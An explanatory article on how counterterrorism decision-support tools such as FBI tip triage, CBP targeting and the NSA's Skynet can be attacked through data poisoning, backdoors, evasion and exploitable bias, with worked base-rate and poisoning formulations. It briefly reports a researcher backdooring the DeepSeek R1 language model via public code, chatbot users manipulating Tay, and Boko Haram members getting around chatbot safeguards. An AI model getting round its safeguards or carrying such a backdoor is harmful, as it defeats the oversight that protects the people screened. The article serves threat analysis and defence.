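# Data poisoning, backdoors and exploitable bias in counterterrorism decision-support tools

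## What counterterrorism decision-support tools do and how they learn

Counterterrorism decision-support tools are programs that score, rank, match or summarise cases for an official, who makes the decision. Border agencies use them to choose passengers for questioning, police forces to prioritise urgent tips, banks to find suspicious payments, and armed forces to propose targets. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which a program learns to recognise suspicious cases from past examples instead of following hand-written rules. An adversary can make such a tool fail by corrupting the material it learns from or reads (data poisoning and related attacks), hiding behaviour in it that only a particular signal triggers (a backdoor), or taking advantage of its existing, predictable errors (exploitable bias). All of these work through the tool's normal process of using old cases to flag new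 ones.

Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) described accurate AI prediction in this field as "speculative but feasible". Agencies now use a good deal of AI, but that does not show that it predicts accurately. Much of what the public knows comes from the inventories of AI uses that US federal agencies must publish. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses for 2025, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Officials classed 35 of those 86 as "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the Department of Justice listed 315 uses, 114 of them high-impact. Many of these uses are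 unrelated to terrorism, and the inventories are incomplete. The FBI's chief AI officer spoke in August 2026 of 139 approved uses, while the bureau's January inventory listed 50, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* also explains that the department withholds some details as sensitive.

### The main kinds of tool

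The oldest kind of counterterrorism decision-support tool screens travellers. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the Automated Targeting System. *Privacy Impact Assessment Update DHS/CBP/PIA-006(e) Automated Targeting System*, a 2017 document that the department filed again in 2025, calls it a "decision support tool". The system compares information about travellers, cargo and vehicles with law-enforcement and intelligence records, using what the department calls risk-based scenarios and assessments.

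Traveller screening involves two different tasks. Watchlist matching checks whether a passenger is someone already on a list, which is mostly a matter of comparing names, birth dates and spellings. Risk assessment picks out people whose journey or records fit a pattern, and who may not be on any list. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* points out that the terrorist watchlist accounts for only a portion of US traveller screening.

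The European Union has designed a travel authorisation system, ETIAS, along similar lines. It will check each application against databases and a watchlist and run it through a profiling tool, and a national unit must review any hit by hand, according to Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*. A central unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, sets the risk indicators. The system is not yet running, and its planned start in autumn 2026 looks likely to be delayed, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*.

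Triage tools rank incoming information. The best documented is the FBI's Complaint Lead Value Probability, put into service in September 2019. According to the Department of Justice's 2023 inventory, the software reads the text of an electronic tip, or the synopsis of a phone call, and calculates the probability that the tip has "lead value", meaning, for instance, that it will lead to a referral to another agency or that it contains a threat to life. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* found in another version of the inventory that the highest-scoring tips go to the front of the queue for human review. FBI officials have said that a person still assesses every tip, but according to the department, social media posts directed to the FBI go forward for review only if they score above a set threshold.

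The tool remains central to the FBI's work. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports that Patel, the FBI director, wrote in May 2026 that every tip now receives a lead value. Related tools search online content. Since January 2025, CBP has used a commercial product that translates text, recognises objects in images and suggests accounts, phone numbers or email addresses that may belong to a traveller. An analyst then checks these against government records, according to the *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* entry in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory.

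Banks do most payment monitoring. In most countries they must by law report suspicious transactions to a government financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Software compares each payment with sanctions lists and the customer's usual behaviour, and raises an alert when it finds a match or unusual behaviour. A bank employee then decides whether to file a report. Government investigators use these reports, but agency inventories largely omit the banks' screening software because they cover the agencies' own software.

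Face recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers, such that two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give different ones. A search returns the stored faces whose numbers are closest. A CBP statement of work from February 2026 puts the product of Clearview AI, a company that has scraped billions of images from the internet, in the agency's National Targeting Center, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. The US Marshals Service also uses Clearview, and the Justice Department says a match is only an investigative lead that officers must corroborate, FedScoop reported. DHS has claimed that its fully operational face recognition systems worked more than 99% of the time on average, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition*. Its example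 was an airport identity check, where a cooperative traveller stands in front of a camera. The figure does not apply to searching billions of scraped pictures for a stranger, which is much harder.

In military target nomination, software picks out objects or people as possible targets and passes them to an officer. The US military began Project Maven in 2017, during the campaign against Islamic State, to find combatants in drone footage using computer vision. In February 2024 it acknowledged that AI had helped find targets it had struck in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The Israeli military's Lavender system reportedly nominates alleged Hamas operatives as targets. Governments publish far less about these systems than about civilian ones, and much of the public information about them comes from press reports and leaks.

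The newest tools are assistants built on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore summarise, translate and answer questions. Nextgov reported that DHS launched an internal chatbot in December 2024. According to Patel's account in the Washington Examiner, AI tools at the FBI's National Threat Operations Center transcribe a call, draft a summary of the threat and compare it with other open complaints. He credits AI triage with stopping a planned school massacre in North Carolina, but the claim rests on his own word. Scoring tools fail by putting a case in the wrong place in the queue, but an assistant can leave a crucial sentence out of a summary, and an examiner who reads only the summary will not know it is missing.

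### How a classifier learns

Triage tools, and many of the other tools, rely on a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "threat" and "ordinary". To see how a classifier learns, suppose a police force has 10,000 old tips. Each tip has a label, the answer the classifier learns from: 1 if the tip turned out to be worth following, 0 if it did not. The tips and labels together are the training data. The developers describe each tip with two numbers, called features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the tip names a time and place and 0 if it does not. The second, x₂, is 1 if the caller knows the person concerned and 0 if not.

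A simple model gives each feature a weight, adds the weights up with a starting value, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If b = −4, w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 2 at some stage of training, a tip with neither feature scores 0.02, one that names a time and place scores 0.18, and one with both features scores 0.62.

Training finds good values for the weights. The program takes a labelled tip, calculates its score and measures the gap between score and label. If the tip that scored 0.18 has the label 1, the gap is 0.82. The program then raises b and w₁, the two values that contributed to the score, by a small amount, such as a tenth of the gap. The same tip now scores 0.21. If the label had been 0, the program would have lowered both values. After many passes through all 10,000 tips, the weights settle where the scores fit the labels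 about as well as the model allows. The program never checks whether a label is true, so a wrong label changes the weights in the same way as a right one.

Other designs work in the same way but have more parts. A neural network has millions or billions of weights. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees into a score, and each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Some screening systems also use rules that officials write by hand. These rules are not learned from data by the system, but officials usually base them on past cases too.

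The operator sets a threshold, and the tool flags every case that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the invented model flags only tips with both features; at 0.1, it also flags tips that merely name a time and place. A flag on a harmless case is a false positive, and a real threat that gets no flag is a false negative, or miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every real threat scores higher than every harmless case.

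An email that FedScoop obtained shows that FBI officials had to consider in 2019 what thresholds to use. The FBI technology specialist who wrote it cited two tips that the new procedure would have closed (the type of tip is redacted). The specialist expected the software to save reviewers work on "junk tips" but warned that it would not catch everything.

### Why most flags are false

Terrorists are very rare among the people these tools examine, and that rarity largely determines how likely a flagged person is to be a real threat. A tool might screen ten million people, of whom 100 are real threats. The base rate, the share of real threats among all cases, is then one in 100,000. The tool might catch 99% of the threats and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else, which would be excellent for any instrument that tries to predict human behaviour.

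| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,098 people with a flag, 99 are threats, or about one in a thousand. Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how likely a cause is once one has seen its sign, gives the same answer for any base rate b, catch rate c and false positive rate f:

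P(threat | flag) = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

Because b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also tiny. For half of its flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one in 101,000 harmless people, roughly a thousandth of the number it flags now. Catching the last remaining threat would barely change the proportion of flags that are right.

Overall accuracy does not show how well a tool finds threats. The tool in the example is right about 99% of the people it screens, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.999% of them and would miss every threat.

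The tool is still useful. It has narrowed ten million people to about 100,000 while keeping 99 of the 100 threats, so an officer who looks at flagged people is about 99 times as likely to meet a threat as one who picks passengers at random. But 999 of every 1,000 flags fall on harmless people, which may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at a passport but plainly is not if it leads to an arrest or an air strike. The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the flag, and so does the damage an adversary can do by causing more false positives.

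### Skynet, an early case

The fullest public record of a counterterrorism classifier is a set of slides that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) prepared in June 2012, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015). The slides describe a programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan through their mobile phones. The NSA had records of about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left the Afghanistan-Pakistan region. The analysts used metadata, the record of where and when a phone connects, to describe each phone by 80 features of movement and use, and then looked for phones that behaved like those of known couriers. The programme did not listen for incriminating words or trace who called known suspects.

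They had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card identity. For comparison, they drew 100,000 other phones in Pakistan at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. To test a model, they trained it on six of the seven examples, hid the seventh among the ordinary phones, and checked how high the model scored it. They repeated this until each of the seven had been hidden once.

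A simple method, which averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones near that average, wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones when the analysts set it to miss half of the couriers. A random forest, also set to miss half, wrongly flagged 0.18%. At that rate, 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* If the country had 100 couriers, a hypothetical number, the random forest would have flagged 50 of them.

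To find more examples, the analysts then searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these in the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 of 55 million phones. The improvement is hard to interpret because the analysts had chosen the new examples partly for their travel, which was also one of the model's inputs. Some of the gain may only mean that the model had learned the analysts' own idea of how a courier moves.

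The analysts had one check outside the test. Among the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 already belonged to people under NSA surveillance, far more than expected by chance, and they took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap is evidence that the scores matched earlier NSA decisions. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore belonged to a man who worked for the news channel Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well leave the same trail as someone who carries their messages.

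Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model. He described the random forest itself as a good algorithm, according to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*. The claim in those headlines goes well beyond the slides, which describe preliminary experiments and a comparison with existing surveillance targets but do not mention any strikes. Some scholars have since written that Skynet's scores were used in CIA drone strikes, which is possible, but the slides don't prove it.

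### Few cases and borrowed labels

Seven examples are too few to support much confidence, however good the algorithm. "Missing half of them" means missing three or four phones, and one courier with unusual habits would shift the figure by 14 percentage points. Even catching all seven would prove little, because a tool that catches only 65% of threats has about a one in twenty chance of doing so. With 80 features and so few positive cases, some features will also separate couriers from everyone else by chance. More data on ordinary people would not solve this, because the shortage is of confirmed threats, and a country with few terrorists cannot collect many. The confirmed cases are also limited to people investigators caught, who may differ from those who got away.

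Agencies therefore use substitutes, mostly earlier official decisions. According to the Department of Justice, the FBI's tip model learned from what past reviewers did with complaints. Its score predicts how a reviewer would treat a tip. If reviewers used to close a certain kind of tip too quickly, the model learns to rank that kind low, and the mistake is rarely discovered because nobody follows up closed tips. A model trained on a watchlist likewise inherits whatever bias went into the list. The Brennan Center's *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* describes the category of "suspected terrorist" itself as nebulous.

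The philosopher Adrian Yee extends this complaint about labels into a general argument against predicting terrorism by machine. Social scientists call terrorism a construct because nobody can observe it directly, as one can observe height, and researchers must define it before they can measure it. Yee asks whether the definition has enough justification among the people it affects (construct legitimacy), whether different models of terrorism give consistent results (criterion validity), and whether a model tracks what its makers designed it to track (construct validity). In his view, most current models fail on all three counts.

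Yee gives plenty of evidence that terrorism has no agreed definition. A review of more than 100 definitions found at most one common element, violence. Even agencies within one country use different definitions, and the choice changes the data a model learns from. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as many incidents as non-state groups did, and a definition that excludes states would leave those incidents out. Yee grants that people can live with such disagreement and even benefit from it. A classifier, however, needs one label per case, so whoever supplies the labels settles a political question for everyone who later relies on the score.

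His case on criterion validity is weaker. He contrasts a model whose developers report 95% accuracy with another whose false positive rate reached 21%, although both used similar satellite data. But the 95% refers to predicting the type of weapon used in an attack and the 21% to predicting where attacks happen, so both results could be correct. A better point is that many of these models rely on the Global Terrorism Database, where the perpetrators of nearly half of the attacks from 2002 to 2019 are unknown, so the models can learn about perpetrators only from the remaining attacks.

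Construct validity can also decay. Yee imagines a model trained on the French meaning of terrorism in the 1790s, which was violence by the government. It would miss nearly every attack that people now call terrorist. Smaller changes in the word's meaning or in how groups operate can happen within a few years. When a model begins to fail, its operators cannot easily tell whether it predicts badly or still accurately predicts what they used to mean by terrorism.

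Yee concludes that governments should not use machine learning to identify members of a general class of "terrorists" or to forecast attacks. At most, they should use it to find specific people they already know about, where enough data exists. Recognising a known al-Qaeda leader in a photograph, for example, does not require a theory of terrorism.

This argument goes too far for some tools. Doctors and courts also work with contested categories, and a model can be useful for clear cases while people disagree about borderline ones. A tip-scoring tool does not need a definition of terrorism if its label is narrow enough, such as "contains a threat to kill", and its operators can check that label against the text. The argument is much stronger against systems like Skynet, which look for people who resemble a category, because a high test score for such a system shows only that the model's output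 matches the labels. Even the use that Yee permits depends on an official having already made the same judgment. Face recognition can establish that a traveller is the person on the list, but it does not check whether the person belongs there.

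## Who could attack these tools, and what access they would need

A counterterrorism tool that learns from few cases and borrowed labels makes many mistakes even without being attacked. An adversary wants to cause particular mistakes or make officials stop trusting the tool. How hard this is depends on the adversary's aim, which parts of the system they can reach, and how much they know about it.

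### Aims, access and knowledge

An attacking group's most obvious aim is to avoid detection by getting its courier, payment or message to score below the tool's threshold. This usually takes precision, because the tool has to fail on those cases while working well enough on the others that its operators notice nothing.

Causing false alarms takes less precision and can have the same result. In the example of ten million travellers, the tool raised about 100,000 flags, 99 of them on real threats. Suppose officers have time to check only that many flags. If an adversary pushes the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the tool raises about 200,000 flags, and officers who check half of them at random will reach about 50 of the 99 threats, even though the tool gives every real threat the same score as before. Officers would miss fewer threats if they checked the highest scores first and the real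 threats were near the top.

An adversary may also want to destroy trust in the tool, which might not require a successful attack. The research institute RAND studied attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure for the British foreign ministry, and found that the mere perception of vulnerability undermines the credibility of UK defence. An agency that suspects its screening tool has been compromised may likewise ignore its flags or switch it off, losing the tool's benefit even if nobody tampered with it.

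Attackers could gain access in four main ways. The first is through public data, such as websites and image collections that developers copy in bulk. Clearview AI built its face database from images on the internet, where anyone can post a picture.

Attackers could also reach these tools through suppliers, including the companies that sell tools or label data and the public repositories from which developers download ready-made models. Hugging Face, one such repository, held 368,944 text-generation models in May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites the figure in a warning about extremist chatbots, but the figure also shows how many models a developer could build on without knowing much about who made them.

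Insiders are employees and contractors who can change the data, the labels or the model. Live inputs are the cases that the tool examines. Anyone who sends a tip, applies to travel or makes a payment supplies one.

Live inputs can later become training data. If a police force retrains its tip model on last year's tips, the callers wrote part of the training data, but they did not choose the labels. The FBI's tip model took its labels from reviewers' decisions, so a caller who wanted to plant a wrong label would have had to mislead a reviewer.

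An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from a vague idea that the agency uses software to full details of the features, weights and threshold. Insiders and suppliers often have both access and knowledge. The people a tool examines usually have little beyond access to its inputs.

### When each attack acts

| Attack | When it acts | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training, or when the operator retrains the model | Training examples or labels, through public data, a supplier, an insider or reused live inputs |
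| Retrieval poisoning | After training, when the tool looks up a source | A source that the tool reads |
| Backdoor | Planted during training or by replacing the model; works when the trigger appears | Training data, a supplier or an insider, and later a live input that carries the trigger |
| Evasion | When the tool examines the case | The adversary's own input or conduct |
| Exploitable bias | When the tool examines the case | A live input, and some knowledge of the tool's usual errors |

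Data poisoning and backdoors are harder to carry out than evasion, but they can last as long as the model stays in use, while evasion has to succeed again with every new case. Retrieval poisoning threatens only tools that look up information, such as assistants built on language models, and not a classifier that scores a tip on its text alone. An adversary who exploits an existing bias does not have to alter the tool or its data, so a search for tampering will find nothing.

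### Evasion

In evasion, the model works as its developers intended, but the adversary changes its input. Suppose a bank scores payments with the same formula as the invented tip classifier. The starting value is −4, and the model adds 2.5 if the amount is unusually large for the customer and 2 if the recipient is new. A large payment to a new recipient scores 0.62 and raises an alert at a threshold of 0.5. If the customer splits the same sum into several ordinary amounts, each payment scores 0.12. Banks have long known this trick and respond by adding up payments over a period, which gives the model a feature that is harder for the customer to change.

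With many features, an adversary can make a large difference through changes too small for a person to notice. In a model that adds up weighted features, an adversary who moves each of n features by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, changes z by:

Δz = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, an adversary who knows the weights can lower z by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 by changing every pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to bring a score of 0.62 down to 0.18. An adversary who does not know the weights has to guess the direction for each pixel, and most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift in z is then √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, which hardly moves the score. Knowing the weights makes the same small changes a hundred times as effective in this example. Keeping a model's details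 secret therefore helps its operator, though less than the example suggests, because changes that fool one model often fool a similar one.

Changing behaviour is harder than changing the pixels in an image. A courier trying to evade a system like Skynet can change some phone habits, but cannot stop travelling and still do the job. Features closely tied to the activity are therefore harder to evade than incidental ones, and a group that has to give up useful conduct to escape notice is already hampered.

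A group can also avoid appearing in the data. Jihadist groups still often move money by cash courier or hawala, an informal transfer system, according to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. A bank's software cannot score a payment that never passes through a bank, so groups that use these methods have less reason to attempt a sophisticated attack on the software.

### States, proxies and insiders

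The most detailed recent comparison of possible attackers is in Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers secret tampering with the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They judge states the most likely to attempt it. States have money, specialists and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, and they can recruit an employee or compromise a supplier. The main deterrent is the risk of getting caught, which would damage their diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. A state might attack a counterterrorism tool to get its own agents through screening or to protect an armed group it supports.

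A proxy group can obtain capabilities from a state that it could not develop itself. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025) gives the example of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, which has jammed Israeli drones with the help of Iranian technology. A corrupted model would be even easier to share, because the group would not have to understand it. A state could plant a backdoor and tell the group only the trigger.

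Sponsors have reasons to hold back, though. In the CSIS paper, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian note that states usually prefer limited, deniable support and worry about what a proxy might do with advanced technology. They expect Iran and similar sponsors to concentrate on influence, cyber disruption, propaganda and targeted help. A state that shared a backdoor it had planted would also risk losing it if a careless proxy used it too often.

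Insiders can do the most damage with the least skill. Most of the data that companies use in the later stages of training is private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that outsiders can rarely reach it without inside help. The same should hold for an agency's case files. Someone who labels tips for a living could mark threats as ordinary without knowing how a classifier works. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, since the threat of prosecution deters some people but legitimate access makes it easier for insiders to succeed. Insiders may have a grievance or a cause, or a foreign intelligence service may have recruited them. A terrorist group could also try to recruit one.

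### How capable terrorist groups are

Banerjee and Aarne also think it moderately likely that terrorist organisations will attempt an attack, but expect these groups to succeed less often than states. The groups would have little money and limited skills, so they would have to rely on crude poisoning of public datasets, which is easier to detect.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than a conventional cyber operation, and it includes "low-resource actors" among those with a plausible route. A poisoner may only have to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it, whereas a hacker usually has to break into a protected system. RAND similarly found that the spread of technology for attacking AI empowers non-state actors. It based that finding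 on five scenarios, which can show what would follow from an attack but not how many groups are able to carry one out.

The primer's cases give only limited support to its view of weaker attackers. Users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, quickly changed its behaviour by talking to it, so an attack can succeed without expertise. But Tay learned from the public in real time, while the FBI's tip model, for example, learned from the bureau's own reviewers. The second case, the Pravda Network, is a Russian-linked influence operation with resources that few terrorist groups could match. The third comes from a study of how corrupted data could mislead a model used with the drug warfarin. The fourth concerns Wikipedia and LAION, a widely used image dataset, and shows that small changes to public sources can get into training data.

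The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Banerjee and Aarne also call poisoning public data relatively easy. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put a backdoor into DeepSeek R1, a language model developed in China, by placing text in public code repositories. They think the difficulty comes afterwards, because an outside attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering, gets into the training data or has the intended effect. An attack is therefore much easier for someone who would be satisfied with any damage to any model than for a group that wants one agency's tool to miss one person.

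Their assessment only partly applies to agency tools. A group cannot easily reach closed case files from outside, so crude poisoning would mostly affect what agencies take from elsewhere, such as scraped pictures or the language model an assistant is built on. But agency datasets can be tiny. Skynet's analysts had so few known couriers that they took further examples from intelligence reports. A false report could have become one of the few positive examples, and feeding false reports to an intelligence service requires no knowledge of machine learning.

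Crude attacks may also be harder to detect in counterterrorism tools than Banerjee and Aarne expect. Banerjee and Aarne rely on performance monitoring and standard tests to reveal that a model has become worse. An agency with very few confirmed threats has little data to test its tool on, so the tool could catch a smaller share of threats for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Do terrorists innovate quickly?

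Whether terrorist groups will overcome these limits depends partly on how fast they adopt new technology. Broekaert and Clarke object to what they call technological determinism, the assumption that extremists adopt every new tool quickly and skilfully while slow-moving agencies fall behind. They argue that groups usually go through a period of failed experiments before they use a technology effectively, and that they tend to choose cheap, simple, off-the-shelf tools. Poisoning an agency's model is none of these, though it could become simpler.

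Broekaert and Clarke also stress practical experience, which a group can't get from a manual and can lose when its members die. Islamic State built increasingly deadly car bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of the group's engineers had been killed. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch published the claim that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted it. Broekaert and Clarke found that the magazine's articles showed a shallow understanding of AI.

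The reason for this caution, according to the CSIS paper, is that a failed experiment can expose a network or kill its members, while guns and bombs work well enough to account for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian also think that terrorist groups lack the AI expertise to evade the algorithms and staff that social media companies use to find their propaganda. But Broekaert and Clarke point out that Islamic State supporters have spread their material through platforms' recommendation algorithms by learning what the algorithms promoted, without needing to corrupt them.

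Groups could still learn. Broekaert and Clarke list data poisoning among the things Islamic State supporters might attempt if their technical skills improve. They also recall that analysts once dismissed the danger from drones because they imagined militants copying large American aircraft, when the militants were adapting small commercial ones. A group that wants to interfere with an agency's tool might likewise try something much simpler than the attacks researchers study.

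### The Boko Haram interviews

The strongest evidence that some groups adopt AI faster than expected comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, one of whose two main factions is aligned with Islamic State. Her study was published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews in person, and former members of both factions described using commercial chatbots to plan attacks, work on weapons and review operations afterwards.

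The interviewees described an organised effort. Both factions had set up AI units, which managed paid accounts and passed answers to commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign operatives brought laptops and trained selected commanders, and one session drew about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Trained users also got around some of the chatbots' safeguards. These accounts differ from earlier assessments. In October 2025, Siboni and Tsipsis called much of the documented use of AI for propaganda and recruitment "experimental, ad hoc, and unsophisticated", and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also saw little sophistication among groups in Africa. Those assessments could easily have missed work done inside camps that left few traces online.

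The interviews are limited as evidence because they rely on what former members remember and choose to tell. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but HSToday reports that the training they described continued into 2025, so some of it may be second-hand. The study also does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said that the interviews supported his view of AI as a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new types of attack.

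Using a chatbot, even against its maker's rules, is a different skill from corrupting an agency's model. A chatbot answers within seconds, and a user who gets a bad answer can rephrase the question. Someone who tries to poison an agency's tool has to find out what data it learns from and place material there, and may then wait months for the agency to retrain it without ever seeing the result. Groups that learn by trial and error would find this particularly difficult. Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used an AI coding tool in place of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. Writing software is closer to the skill needed to attack a model, but an outsider cannot test an agency's model the way the Houthis could test their software.

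Banerjee and Aarne's reassuring judgement assumes that terrorists have limited money and skill. The interviews weaken that assumption, because the Boko Haram factions found money for subscriptions and recruited foreign teachers for their commanders. Banerjee and Aarne also expect better AI to give moderately skilled attackers abilities that once required a state's resources. Their judgement describes groups as they were in early 2026 or before, and it could quickly become outdated.

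### What the lack of public cases means

The published work on these threats contains little direct evidence about counterterrorism tools. None of the four cases in Hershkovitz's primer involves such a tool, Broekaert and Clarke treat data poisoning by Islamic State supporters as a future possibility, and Pliny's target was a general-purpose language model. These works are not comprehensive lists of incidents, so an attack on a counterterrorism tool could have happened, and even become public, without appearing in them.

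Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone has attacked these tools. The public learns of an attack only if the agency notices that something is wrong, recognises it as an attack and discloses it. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, only one attack in ten becomes public. By Bayes' theorem, an analyst who thought there was a 20% chance that a certain tool had been attacked should lower that estimate only to about 18% after finding no report of an attack. If nine attacks in ten became public, the analyst should lower it to about 2%.

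Counterterrorism is probably closer to the first case. The FBI's public inventory left out many of its AI uses, and the public learned about Skynet only from leaked slides. Outsiders can hardly know that someone has corrupted a tool if they do not know it exists. Broekaert and Clarke similarly say that the small number of known plots in which terrorists used chatbots reflects how little researchers can see.

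But the lack of public cases still lowers the analyst's estimate in both examples, though only slightly in the first. Even if agencies would conceal an attack, that is no reason to raise the estimate. Any cases that become public will also be a biased sample, because agencies are more likely to notice clumsy attacks than careful ones. A public record of only crude attempts would therefore not show that every attacker was crude.

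## Poisoning the data a model learns from

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. An attacker adds false records, alters genuine ones or changes their labels, and the agency then trains its model on the corrupted data.

Accidental errors and drift can do similar damage without an adversary. A clerk who types the wrong code, or an investigator who closes a case too early, puts a false label into the data. With drift, the old records are accurate but out of date. For example, if couriers change how they use their phones, a model trained on their old habits stops recognising them. An adversary who poisons the data chooses false records for their effect, so they can all bias the model in the same direction, whereas accidental errors often partly cancel out.

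### Working out which records to add

In evasion, the adversary deals with a finished model. A poisoner has to influence a model that does not exist yet and that somebody else will train. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, express this as a problem on two levels. With simpler symbols than theirs, it reads:

choose P to maximise E(V, θ*),

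where θ* is the θ that minimises G(D ∪ P, θ)

The second line describes the defender's training. D is the set of clean records, P is the set the adversary adds, and D ∪ P is the two combined, which the defender takes to be a single dataset. θ is the model's weights, and G is the total gap between scores and labels across all the training records. θ* is the set of weights at the end of training.

The first line describes the adversary's aim. V is a set of genuine cases used to judge success, and E is the model's error on them. The adversary controls only P, and each choice of P leads to a different θ*, so choosing well requires predicting how P will affect the defender's training. P can contain only records that could plausibly get into the dataset.

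An exact solution could mean retraining the model for every possible P, and the early methods were too slow for large neural networks. Later methods use shortcuts. For instance, the attacker might train a substitute model on similar data, work out which records would corrupt it, and hope that they also corrupt the real one.

Published experiments usually give the simulated attacker data similar to the defender's. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) hid the defender's records from the attacker but supplied a separate sample from the same source. A terrorist group has no comparable sample of the FBI's tips or the NSA's phone records, so success rates from these experiments probably overstate what it could do. An insider's access would be much closer to what the experiments assume.

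### Kinds of poisoning

In indiscriminate poisoning, V contains all kinds of cases and the adversary wants the model to perform badly overall. Cinà and colleagues consider it unclear whether such attacks can seriously damage large neural networks in practice, because the methods that work on these networks assume the adversary controls a large share of the training data. A model that performs badly on everything is also likely to fail the agency's own tests before anyone uses it.

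Targeted poisoning aims at particular cases, such as one person's travel application. The adversary wants the model to be wrong about those and right about everything else, so the first line of the formula becomes:

choose P to minimise E(V, θ*) + E(T, θ*)

T contains the target cases, paired with the answers the adversary wants instead of the true ones. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary cases so that nobody becomes suspicious.

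Subpopulation poisoning, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced, aims at a whole group of similar cases. They measure target damage, which is the rise in the model's error rate within the group, and collateral damage, which is the rise outside it. The attack becomes targeted when the group is a single case and indiscriminate when the group includes everyone. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes the target as a distribution instead of a list of known points, so the attack should also work on cases that did not exist when the adversary planned it. This would suit a terrorist group that does not know who will travel next year but knows what its couriers tend to have in common.

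Clean-label poisoning can serve several of these aims. The poisoned records carry correct labels, so an official who checks every label finds nothing wrong. In one version, the attacker slightly alters a photograph so that the network's internal description of it resembles that of a target picture. When the network learns the first picture's label, it tends to apply that label to the target too. According to Cinà and colleagues, this attack is less effective when the attacker does not know exactly how the network turns pictures into numbers.

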